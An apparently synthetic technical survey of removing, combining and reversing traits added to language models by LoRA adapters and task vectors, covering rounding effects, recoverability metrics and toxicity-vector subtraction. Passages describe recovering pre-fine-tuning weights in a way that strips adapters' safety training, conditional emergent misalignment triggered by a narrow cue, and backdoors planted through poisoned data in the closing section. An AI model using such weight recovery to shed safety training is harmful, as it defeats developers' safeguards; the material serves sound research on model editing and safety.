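# Removing, combining and reversing dispositions added to language models through adapters

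## What an adapter changes, and what a clean removal would be

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that a developer adds to a language model to change its behavior without altering the original weights. Some adapters teach a skill, such as turning plain questions into database queries. Others give the model a disposition, such as a persona, a habit of refusing harmful requests or a tendency to flatter. Because adapters are small and separate from the original weights, their design suggests that developers can remove, combine or reverse them. How far this is true depends on the operation and on how closely someone examines the resulting model.

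### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

A language model computes the probability of each possible next piece of text by passing lists of numbers through a series of weight matrices, large tables of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, so each variant is a new model as large as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, each variant takes up about 350 gigabytes.

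Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which is now the commonest kind of adapter. Their hypothesis was that the change a model needs in order to learn a new task is far simpler than the model itself, and so fits into far fewer numbers. Take one weight matrix of the original model, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it, so that training cannot alter it, and adds a second term:

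W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B is a matrix with d rows and r columns, and A is a matrix with r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which the developer chooses and keeps small. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts. W₀ multiplies the input as before, while A reduces the same input to r numbers and B expands those to d numbers, and the model adds the two results. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so a model with a new adapter behaves exactly as it did without one.

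A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is one trained number for every 128 in the full matrix. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only some of the matrices, which shrank the file stored for each variant by a factor of about 10,000. But a rank-16 adapter can change a matrix along at most 16 independent directions, whatever the training data contain.

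### Why a disposition is not a task

A weight change is the difference between a model's weights after and before a piece of training. For a LoRA adapter it is (α/r)BA in each adapted matrix and zero everywhere else. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated the whole weight change as a single vector, the task vector:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

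where θ stands for all of a model's weights at once. One can scale this vector and add it to any model with the same architecture, giving θ + λτ. Adding it to the original model with λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model. A smaller λ gives a weaker dose, and a negative λ moves the weights the opposite way.

For this arithmetic to be predictable, each vector should affect only its own task's inputs. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) defines this condition precisely, giving each task its own region of inputs that overlaps with no other. A model satisfies the condition if, with several task vectors added, it responds to an input from one task's region as though only that task's vector were present, and to an input outside every region as the original model would. The experiments used CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, on tasks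 such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. In these experiments, the condition held approximately near the original weights and broke down as the scaling grew past 1.

Photographs of cars are easy to distinguish from handwritten digits, but flattery isn't confined to one kind of input. It can appear in a reply about a poem, a tax return or a broken program, and a persona can affect the same three replies. There are therefore hardly any prompts on which an adapter for such a disposition should leave the original behaviour unchanged, and two dispositions act on the same prompt at the same time. Refusal is an intermediate case. It belongs mostly to harmful requests, but the boundary between harmful and harmless is blurred, and an overly strong safety adapter may make the model refuse harmless requests too.

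This removes the main theoretical reason to expect that adding and subtracting dispositions will work, though it doesn't prove that doing so must fail. The guarantee is uncertain even for tasks. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that it holds if a model uses separate internal features for separate tasks, but notes that real models rarely do. Early work on merging models mostly combined skills such as reasoning, and researchers turned to chat style and personality only later (*Personality Vector*, 2025), so good results on skills are weak evidence about traits.

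### Five operations on the weights

Hugging Face's *LoRA* page documents most of the relevant operations as commands in PEFT, the company's software library for adapters. The base model here is the model the adapter belongs to, usually one that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

| Operation | What happens to the weights | PEFT command |
|---|---|---|
| Detach | The model stops adding (α/r)BA; W₀ never changed | `unload`, `delete_adapter` |
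| Fold in | W₀ + (α/r)BA replaces W₀ | `merge_adapter`, `merge_and_unload` |
| Subtract | λτ comes off the weights | `unmerge_adapter`, for a folded-in adapter at λ = 1 |
| Train away | Further training adds a new weight change on top of the old one | none; this is ordinary training |
| Merge | Scaled weight changes from several adapters go into one | `add_weighted_adapter` |

In PEFT's command names, "merge" usually means folding one adapter into the base weights, whereas in research papers it usually means combining several adapters or models. Here "merge" has only the second meaning. Folding an adapter in makes the model run faster, because the adapter no longer requires a separate computation, but the adapter can then no longer be detached. Someone who still has the adapter can subtract it from the weights. The command `merge_and_unload` does not keep the adapter's weights in memory,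 so anyone who receives only the resulting model has nothing to subtract.

Subtraction also has two different aims, removal and reversal. Subtracting τ from a model that contains it moves the model back towards the base model. Reversal starts from the base model, which never contained τ, and subtracting τ there gives a model on the opposite side of the base model from the fine-tuned one. Ilharco and colleagues describe this as extrapolation. If τ came from training a model to flatter, the hope is that subtracting it makes the base model less flattering than it was at the start.

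Training a trait away adds a second weight change to the first, and nothing in the procedure requires the second to cancel the first. Even so, this is the operation people most easily mistake for undoing the original change. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested a related case by fine-tuning models whose weights had been deliberately edited to steer behaviour. The edit altered the strength of one chosen direction in certain matrices. On average, fine-tuning reversed 0.4 per cent of the edit, and no run reversed more than 2 per cent. Yet in some runs the behaviour reverted substantially, which means those models had returned to something like their old behaviour through other weight changes.

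### Four tests of a clean removal

Whether a removal is clean depends on which model the result is compared with. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning" (removing the influence of chosen training data), asks anyone who claims such a removal to name the reference model. With a single adapter, the reference is the base model, which still exists. When one adapter carries both a trait and a useful skill, the right reference is a model that learned the skill but not the trait, and someone would have to train that model.

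Judged against a reference, a clean removal must eliminate the trait under new phrasings as well as familiar ones. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught nine small open models a set of invented facts, tried various ways of removing some of them, and compared the results with models that had never seen the removed facts. Many of the treated models matched the reference on the phrasings used in training, but on new paraphrases they still gave the removed facts roughly seventeen times as much probability as a model that had never learned them. A disposition is also harder to specify than a fact because it can appear in many more ways.

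A clean removal must leave other behaviour unchanged, and the same experiment shows why this needs its own test. Yang and Yeung had taught their models some facts to keep as well as the facts to remove, so restoring the weights from before the training removed both. A removal can also leave too much behind. *Position* points out that the model should keep the abilities that the reference model has and no others.

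After a clean removal, the model's outputs must match those of the reference model on both ordinary and rare inputs, which is a stricter test than checking for particular answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe a model whose score on a standard forgetting benchmark improved from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 is best, while it still repeated word for word the answers it was meant to forget. They instead compare the probabilities that the tested model and the reference model give to each other's outputs. How close the match should be depends on the reference model. When Yang and Yeung retrained theirs on the same data, its results on individual facts shifted by 0.93 or less (in units of log-probability) for nine facts in ten, so a gap smaller than that means little. A stored base model doesn't have this retraining noise, so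 a much tighter standard is reasonable for a detached adapter.

Finally, the model must not relearn the trait faster than it learned it the first time. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) warns that a model can pass tests of its outputs while recoverable traces of the trait remain in its internal representations. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found that earlier training can speed up a trait's return after its visible effects have weakened.

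Restoring the exact weights of the reference model satisfies all four tests. Any other removal needs a separate check for each test. In principle, matching the reference model's outputs on every possible input would also show that the trait is gone and the rest is intact, but nobody can try every input. Even a perfect match would not show how easily the model could relearn the trait, because two models can give the same answers from different weights.

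### The recoverability factor

It would be convenient to have one number for how complete a removal was. The usual ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For language models p and q, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, give it as

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

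with the sum running over every possible text y. In words: take the texts that p would produce, ask how many times likelier each one is under p than under q, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Researchers normally compute it prompt by prompt and report the average over a set of prompts. Since nobody can add up infinitely many texts, they often estimate it from samples, and a small sample can even yield a negative estimate of a quantity that cannot be negative.

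Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, turned this into a recoverability factor:

RF = 1 − KL(reference, restored) / KL(reference, adapted)

The denominator is how far the adapter moved the model from the base model, and the numerator is how far from the base it remains after the removal. If the divergence from the base model is 0.40 with the adapter and 0.02 after the removal, the factor is 1 − 0.02/0.40 = 0.95. A factor of 1 means a complete return on the prompts tested, and 0 means the removal brought the model no closer. Konduru used the measure to compare detached adapters with overwritten weights on one fixed set of prompts.

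The score relies on an average, which is a serious weakness. In a test with 1,000 prompts, one restored model might still flatter slightly on every prompt, with a divergence of 0.02 each time. Another might match the base model perfectly on 990 prompts and show a divergence of 2.0 on the other ten. Both models average 0.02 and score 0.95, though the second still has the trait at full strength on those ten prompts.

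A trait can be confined to a small set of inputs, where an average over ordinary prompts would miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. They then tested for emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples, and found none on generic questions. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Nobody had tried to remove a trait from this model; the harmless recipes in the training data had confined the misalignment to a small set of inputs.

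Konduru's partial remedy is a leakage score, which computes the divergence for each prompt separately and flags any prompt above a chosen threshold. It would flag the ten bad prompts in the example, but only because the test set included them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can behave safely throughout a small trial and still fail once it handles billions of requests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also found that estimates of how often severe behaviour occurs varied substantially with the pool of prompts the testers sampled. A recoverability factor is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts used to measure it.

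The other weakness concerns removals that go too far. Konduru states that the factor lies between 0 and 1, but the formula allows negative values. If someone subtracts too much and the restored model ends up at a divergence of 0.60, the factor is 1 − 0.60/0.40 = −0.5. This is realistic, since Cho and colleagues found that many unlearning methods left a model further from its reference than it had been before treatment. A negative value reveals the problem, but a milder overshoot does not, because KL divergence measures how far the restored model is from the base model, not in which direction. A model that has become slightly too harsh, at a divergence of 0.02, gets the same 0.95 as one at that divergence that is still slightly too flattering. Telling them apart requires measuring flattery directly in both the restored model and the base model.

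## Detaching an adapter and restoring the original weights

Detaching the adapter is the only removal method that passes all four tests by construction. Training never changed W₀, so without the adapter the model runs on its original weights. On the same hardware and at the same precision, it gives the same probabilities as the base model on every prompt, even rare ones. It will also relearn the trait at the same rate as the base model.

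This exactness comes from how the adapter is stored, not from how the model learned the trait. Suppose an adapter makes a model flatter its users, and a developer merges a copy of that adapter into a second copy of the base model. The two models give identical answers, apart from rounding. Deleting the small adapter file removes the flattery from the first model, but the second has no separate file to delete. Full fine-tuning can also be reversed exactly if the developer saves the changes to all the weights as one large difference file, which can be loaded on top of the original weights and later left out. So a clean detachment is no evidence that the trait was confined to one part of the network, or that the change left other behaviour unaffected while it was loaded.

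The guarantee holds only if the base weights stayed frozen, and some adapter settings change them. Hugging Face's *LoRA* page describes a method called PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the strongest components of W₀ and removes those components from the stored base matrix. Detaching such an adapter leaves the base model without them. To fix this, the developer can subtract the adapter's starting values from its final ones, which gives an ordinary LoRA adapter for the original base model. Two other methods, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, also alter the base weights before training. If the developer trains the model's bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output) along with the adapter, switching the adapter off does not restore the base model's outputs.

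Detaching an adapter restores the model it was attached to, which may not be the adapter's declared base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that only 7.5 per cent of 80 public adapters passed an audit for their declared base model.

### Folding an adapter in and taking it out again

In exact arithmetic, a folded-in adapter is just as easy to remove, since (W₀ + BA) − BA = W₀, where BA includes the factor α/r. But computers round, and many models store their weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with only about two or three significant digits. BF16 has 128 evenly spaced values between 1 and 2, about 0.0078 apart. Between 0.5 and 1, the values are about 0.0039 apart.

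If an adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 1.0, the sum, 1.003, lies between the representable values 1.0 and 1.0078 and rounds to 1.0, so the adapter's contribution disappears. Subtracting the same 0.003 then gives 0.997, which lies between 0.9961 and 1.0 and rounds to 0.9961. The weight ends up about 0.004 too low instead of returning to 1.0.

The same addition and subtraction restore a weight of 1.5 exactly, because the spacing is 0.0078 on both sides of it and both 1.503 and 1.497 round to 1.5. The example at 1.0 fails because the spacing changes there. In general, adding BA to a weight leaves a rounding error of at most half a step, so subtracting the same BA gives a value within half a step of the original, which rounds back to it. This works as long as the weight stays between the same two powers of two throughout. Errors arise for weights that cross a power of two, and for weights so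 close to zero that the adapter's change is as large as they are. The BA subtracted must also be the one that was added, since a vector from a separate training run would not cancel it even in exact arithmetic.

Rounding therefore does more damage when an adapter is merged into the weights than when it is subtracted. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured the loss from merging on a 120-billion-weight version of NVIDIA's open model Nemotron-3.5. Their adapter was designed to change the model only slightly while improving its work on long coding tasks, and the median change to a weight was 1.5 per cent of one BF16 rounding step. When they merged it, only 2.6 per cent of the adapted weights changed, and the update lost 66 per cent of its norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The remaining update also pointed in a rather different direction,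 with a cosine similarity to the trained one of about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Larger updates lose less to rounding because more weights reach the next available value.

Subtracting an adapter at a higher precision than the folded model uses can overshoot the original weights. In these figures, only about 9 per cent of the trained change, measured along its own direction, was present in the folded weights. If someone converts those weights to 32-bit numbers, subtracts all of BA and keeps the result in 32 bits, they remove the full change from a model that contained 9 per cent of it. This leaves the base model plus roughly 91 per cent of the adapter with its sign reversed. If the adapter had added flattery, the resulting model might flatter less than the base model. Rounding the result back to BF16 would erase most of the overshoot. Sandha and colleagues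 did not run this experiment, but it follows from their numbers that a subtraction should use the same number format as the folding.

### Quantised weights and changes in behaviour

Quantisation stores weights in even fewer bits, usually eight or four, to save memory. A common 4-bit format, NVFP4, divides the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale. Within a block, each weight can only be zero or one of seven sizes, positive or negative. When Sandha and colleagues folded the same adapter into NVIDIA's mixed 8-bit and 4-bit release, 93 per cent of the change was lost, and none of the 4-bit weights changed. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) explains why a more careful conversion doesn't help. The base weights are already exactly storable values, and the typical update in its tests was 45 to 200 times too small to reach the next rounding boundary. Any method that rounds the adapted weights to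 the closest storable values will therefore mostly return the base weights. The folded model scored 75.6 per cent on the test task and the base model scored 74.0, a difference within the margin of error.

Merging a small adapter into a heavily quantised model may leave the base weights unchanged, so restoring them is hardly the problem. Keeping the trait requires keeping the adapter separate. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) reports that merging an adapter into 4-bit weights preserved 34 per cent of its effect in one matrix, 2 per cent in another and 18 per cent in the model's final scores for each possible next token. The adapter was therefore kept separate, where it took up 42 megabytes and did not measurably slow text generation. Even a separate adapter isn't always applied correctly. Sandha and colleagues found that BF16 rounding cut an adapter to between 40 and 50 per cent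 of its intended strength in a smaller model, and that their serving software silently skipped 80 of the matrices another adapter was supposed to change.

Several groups have measured how folding an adapter into a model's weights changes the model's behaviour. Of these, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied the behaviour closest to a disposition, in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained adapters to stop two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from changing their answers when the prompt contained a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Folding the adapters into BF16 weights shifted the results of 48 of 51 trained models by more than a tolerance they had set in advance. They then switched to evaluating their adapters unfolded.

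Sandha and colleagues found that folding erased the intended improvement. With an ordinarily trained adapter folded in, the model scored 63.5 on a test of command-line work, against 63.3 for the base model. With a second adapter, trained on the same data but with the rounding applied at every training step, it scored 69.1. Both adapters changed the folded weights by the same amount, so the size of the surviving change did not determine how much of the behaviour survived.

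Results from image and video models are mixed. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) reports that a folded BF16 version of its image model matched the unfolded one to within 0.2 points on every measure but one. In *Sol-H3* (2026), folding an adapter into a video generator changed the scene and put grid-like patterns around some butterflies. Both findings can be true because average scores can stay level while individual outputs change. In *Model merging leads to different output*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user compared one sentence's internal representation before and after folding and found that only about 10 per cent of its 4,096 numbers were identical. Someone replied that some loss of precision is inevitable and that it grows with stronger quantisation.

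These studies all measured the effects of folding an adapter in. None of them subtracted the adapter again and tested the restored model's behaviour. The arithmetic suggests that subtracting the same adapter in the same number format would leave only a small error in the weights, but the BF16 results above show that small differences in weights can change answers.

### Konduru's argument for structural irreversibility

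Konduru argues that changes to a model's shared weights generally cannot be undone, and that adapters avoid this problem.

1. A model has core weights, θ, and may also have separate behavioural weights, φ, such as an adapter. The model's identity is the behaviour that θ produces alone.
2. Ordinary fine-tuning overwrites θ.
3. The same core weights support many behaviours at once, so a change made for one purpose becomes entangled with the others.
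4. Someone who has only the changed weights must search for the original ones among a vast number of possibilities, with no guarantee of finding them.
5. Without a saved copy of θ or a full retraining, no general procedure can therefore restore the original behaviour.

Konduru calls this structural irreversibility. An adapter avoids it because it changes only φ, and discarding φ leaves θ as it was.

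Restoring the original weights depends on having a record of either those weights or the change, so the claim about entanglement adds nothing to the conclusion. Even if fine-tuning changed only one weight, which affected only one behaviour, nobody could work out the weight's exact old value from the changed model alone. A folded-in adapter alters many shared weights, yet anyone who kept BA can subtract it, up to rounding, without a copy of θ. The adapter method keeps a record throughout, because the frozen base weights are the saved copy.

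The formal version also has a gap. Konduru argues that recovery "is not guaranteed" and then states that, except in degenerate cases, some minimum difference from the original must always remain. The first claim does not establish the second, because recovery that is difficult may still be possible. Konduru also notes that different weights can produce similar outputs, but this makes the original behaviour easier to restore, since a repair does not have to recover the original weights.

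The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, two small open models. Konduru altered their weights directly at three intensities and measured the KL divergence from the original model afterwards:

| Intensity of the change | KL, 1.5B model | KL, 3B model | Recoverability factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.169 | 0.355 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 6.347 | 8.780 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 14.747 | 15.581 | 0 |

After removal of an adapter, by contrast, the divergence fell below 0.000001 and the factor was 1.

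The recoverability factors of zero result from the experiment's design and don't measure how hard the changes were to reverse. The factor is 1 minus the ratio of the divergence after restoration to the divergence before it. Konduru kept no copy of the original weights and reports that no restoration took place, so the two divergences were equal and the factor was 0. Restoring the weights from a saved copy would have made every factor 1.

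The type of change also matters. Konduru's category of direct weight changes includes unstructured perturbation, which disturbs the weights without training them towards anything, and the numbers in the table come from changes of this kind. Konduru lists structured fine-tuning separately, with a factor of 0 but no divergence figures beyond "> 0". At the highest intensity of perturbation, a second measure of divergence came within 1 per cent of its maximum, so the altered models' outputs had almost nothing in common with the originals', whereas training a model to be more flattering does not normally destroy it.

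The paper also reports its result inconsistently. Elsewhere it lists recoverability after weight changes as 30 per cent for the 1.5B model, 40 per cent for the 3B model and 10 per cent for a 7B model that its description of the experiments omits. Konduru's advice to keep new behaviour in a removable part is sound, but the experiments show only that a model stays changed when nobody restores it.

### Estimating the original weights without a saved copy

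A fairer test would measure how closely someone can recover the original weights without having kept a copy. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) had already shown, in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, that the weights can be recovered almost exactly, given enough related models. They assumed access to several fine-tuned versions of one original model, each with a different LoRA adapter merged into its weights, but not to the adapters themselves. Each version is then the same original matrix plus its own low-rank change. Many different originals could have produced any one version, but far fewer are consistent with all of them, and a numerical search can estimate the matrix they share. The search requires neither training data nor running the model.

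Five fine-tuned versions were enough to recover the original weights of an image classifier and of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose adapters came from a public marketplace. On a measure of visible difference, images from the fine-tuned generators differed from the original's by 0.514, while images from the recovered generator differed by 0.009. For the language model Mistral-7B, Horwitz and colleagues used twelve versions to undo training on example conversations and eight to undo training on human preferences. The recovered models gave responses very similar to the originals'. Recovering the original weights is convenient but also a safety concern, because the recovered model lacks any safety training the adapters had added.

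The method needs several versions with the same ancestor, and Horwitz and colleagues tested it only on LoRA adapters. They did not test full fine-tuning, which is probably the hardest case. They knew of no defence against the method and expected later ones to need fewer versions. More recent findings on rounding complicate recovery, because the difference between a rounded model and its original is no longer exactly low-rank. The 2024 result still counts against a blanket claim of irreversibility, because the method used neither a saved copy nor retraining. Konduru's paper does not cite this result.

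### What detaching cannot undo

Detaching an adapter restores the original weights but does not undo what the model produced while the adapter was active. One thing that can remain is the model's cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model need not reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. Hugging Face's *LoRA* page warns that a cache filled while an adapter was active is "tainted" and unfit for the base model. If an operator detaches a persona adapter halfway through a conversation and keeps the cache, the persona can continue to influence the replies. Even if the operator clears the cache, the persona's earlier replies remain in the transcript, which the base model uses as context.

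Detaching an adapter does not undo the effects of text that has already been used outside the system. If a developer has used a flattering model's answers to train a second model, deleting the first model's adapter changes nothing in the second. Any flattery the second model picked up is in its own weights and would have to be removed separately.

Later training complicates detachment. In one test, Gupta and colleagues froze their first adapter and trained a second on top of it with general instruction data. The second adapter learned to work with the base model and the first adapter together, so detaching only the first would leave the second on a base model it had never been trained to work with alone. The proper comparison would be with a base model that had received the second round of training without the first adapter, which would have to be trained separately. If the later training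 changed the base weights while the adapter was active, detaching the adapter no longer restores the original base model, which can be recovered only from a copy saved before that training.

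## Subtracting a trait from the weights

An adapter merged into a model's weights can no longer be detached, so removing its trait without further training requires subtracting a task vector. Researchers use "subtraction" for three different operations, and success with one is weak evidence about the others.

### Which vector comes off which model

The simplest operation is to subtract τ, the weight change that installed the trait. If someone kept τ, this restores the original weights, θ₀, apart from rounding, as with a folded-in adapter.

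Often nobody has kept the weight change that produced the trait, as when a developer downloads a model that already flatters its users. The developer can then train a second change that produces the same trait and subtract that instead, but it will not match the missing one. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, compared task vectors for the same image dataset and found cosine similarities of only 0.54 to 0.56. At 0.56, even the best-scaled subtraction leaves √(1 − 0.56²), or 83 per cent, of the original change's length in the weights. Subtracting such a substitute therefore cannot restore the original weights. It removes the trait only if the part left behind no longer produces it, which someone has to test.

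The remaining operation, reversal, subtracts λτ from the base model's weights to give θ₀ − λτ. It is meant for traits from the model's original training, where there is no separate weight change to remove. Reversal has no obvious reference model because nobody has a copy of the base model that learned everything except the trait. Researchers can therefore measure only how far the trait fell and what else changed.

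### Negating a LoRA adapter

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, worked out how to apply subtraction to adapters. With LoRA there is an easy mistake to make. The adapter's effect is the product BA, so flipping the sign of every number in the adapter changes nothing:

(−B)(−A) = BA

Flipping the sign of either B or A, but not both, reverses the effect. Zhang and colleagues flip B. Scaling has the same problem, because halving both matrices leaves a quarter of the effect instead of half.

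Other types of adapter are negated differently. (IA)³ multiplies some of the model's internal values by trained numbers that start at 1, so negating it means replacing each number with 2 minus that number. For example, a multiplier that training raised to 1.3 becomes 0.7.

Subtracting one LoRA adapter from another is less tidy. Zhang and colleagues combine the B matrices and the A matrices separately, which gives

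(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ − B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ − B₂A₁

The last two terms belong to neither adapter. If both adapters have nearly the same A, these terms only double the intended difference, which scaling can correct. That is a good reason to start both adapters from the same random values, as Zhang and colleagues did in most of their experiments. Computing each adapter's product BA before subtracting avoids the extra terms.

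### The first results were reversals

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the idea of subtracting task vectors. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small OpenAI language model from 2019, on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 out of 1. They then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model, sampled 1,000 outputs and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. To check the model's other abilities, they measured its perplexity, which is how badly it predicts text, on a standard collection of text.

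| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered, not only its size. Without such a direction to follow, training the model to avoid toxic comments eliminated toxic outputs but also destroyed the model's ability to predict text (last row).

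Ilharco and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CLIP ViT-L/14, a large image model. Across eight recognition tasks, subtracting the vector for a task reduced average accuracy on that task from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent. Accuracy on a control task, recognising everyday objects, fell from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered control accuracy just as much, but left average accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9 per cent.

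Both experiments subtracted a vector that had never been added to the starting model. GPT-2 already produced toxic text in 4.8 per cent of its outputs, and CLIP could already recognise the images. These experiments are reversals, and they show that a developer can reduce an existing tendency below its original level. They do not show that subtraction can remove a trait installed by another method or return a model to an earlier state.

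Zhang and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with a LoRA adapter. Subtracting it cut toxic outputs from 5.8 to 0.1 per cent and raised perplexity from 16.44 to 16.67. In the same tests, full fine-tuning added more toxicity than LoRA (50.2 per cent toxic outputs against 34.3) but removed less when subtracted, leaving 2.0 per cent of outputs toxic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adapters disturb unrelated abilities less because they change fewer numbers.

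They also tested Alpaca-LoRA, an instruction-following model. They trained it further on toxic instructions and replies, then subtracted 0.4 times the resulting weight change from the original Alpaca-LoRA. On 100 toxic instructions, the number of toxic replies fell from 20 to 6. On 100 ordinary instructions, no replies were toxic before or after, though GPT-4's rating of their helpfulness fell from 7.87 to 7.63. This is also a reversal, and it is closer to a test of a disposition than the GPT-2 experiment was, because the researchers checked both prompts that brought out the trait and prompts that did not.

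### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use the name weight disentanglement for their condition that each task vector should affect only its own region of inputs. Written as a formula, it requires a model f's output on any input x to split into separate pieces:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T)

Here α₁ to α_T are the scaling factors. Each piece g₁ to g_T is zero outside its own task's region of inputs, and g₀ is zero inside all of those regions. Since the regions do not overlap, only one piece is active for any given input.

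Real models meet this condition only approximately, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also define a disentanglement error for a pair of tasks:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = E₁[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))] + E₂[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))]

E₁ is an average over the first task's inputs, and E₂ is an average over the second's. In the experiments, dist is 1 if the two models' predicted labels differ and 0 if they match. If adding the digit vector changes the predicted label for 3 per cent of car photographs, and adding the car vector changes it for 2 per cent of digits, the error is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05.

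A trait that is active on all inputs cannot satisfy this definition, because it leaves no separate region for anything else. The error measure also stops being useful. Suppose a developer adds a vector for formal language and subtracts one for flattery. The reply to almost any prompt should now be both formal and unflattering, so it should differ from the reply with either change alone. The formula would count that desired difference as an error.

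Dispositions therefore need a different condition, under which two changes can act on the same input without distorting each other. A linearised model comes close. It replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the original weights:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

In a linearised model, the output changes in proportion to the change in each weight, at a rate given by ∇f. Subtracting the task vector τ therefore shifts the output by exactly as much as adding it, in the opposite direction. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned linearised CLIP models and found that subtraction worked better in them than in ordinary models. For ViT-L/14, accuracy on the target task fell to 7.9 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent for the ordinary model, while accuracy on the control task was 72.5 per cent in both.

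Ordinary networks are not linear, and the same experiments show that CLIP relies on its non-linear parts when it learns a task, so subtracting τ does not necessarily have the opposite effect of adding it. Training tested the model at θ₀ + τ but never at θ₀ − τ. Even in a perfectly linear network, subtracting τ would remove more than the trait, because τ contains everything the model learned from the training examples. For example, subtracting a vector trained on toxic comments also subtracts whatever the model learned from them about informal writing, sentence length or following a prompt.

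### Subtracting only part of a vector

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, tried to separate the toxic part of a vector from the rest. They assumed that whatever a toxic vector shares with unrelated vectors is probably not toxicity.

1. For each layer, they find the directions in which each weight change can alter the layer's output.
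2. They build a projection for each vector, an operation that keeps those directions and discards all others.
3. They apply the projections one after another. A direction that every vector shares survives with a factor of 1, and a direction that is missing from one of them shrinks towards 0.
4. They treat directions with a factor above 0.85 as shared, take them out of the toxic vector and subtract only what is left.

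The experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. The shared directions came from seven other fine-tuned models, including models trained on physics and on Roman history. The control score is an average over four tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Version of LLaMA-2-7B | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
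| Whole toxic vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Only the unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

Plain subtraction was much less effective here than on GPT-2. It hardly reduced toxicity on one of the two benchmarks, and it lowered scores on the control tests by more than four points. A similar loss could easily have gone unnoticed on GPT-2, where the only side effect measured was a small rise in perplexity.

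Subtracting only the unique part did far better on both counts. But what counts as unique depends on which other vectors it is compared with. When Damirchi and colleagues used only two vectors to find the shared directions, performance on the control tasks suffered most. To isolate flattery this way, a developer would need a good collection of adapters that resemble the flattering one in everything except flattery. Damirchi and colleagues also trained their toxic vectors on the same two datasets they used for testing, so the results do not show how well the method handles other kinds of toxicity.

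### Backdoors, which have their own inputs

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, usually by poisoning its training data. When the input contains a trigger, such as a small square patch in a photograph, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. On all other inputs it behaves normally. Backdoors should be among the easiest behaviours to subtract, because images with the trigger and images without it form two separate regions.

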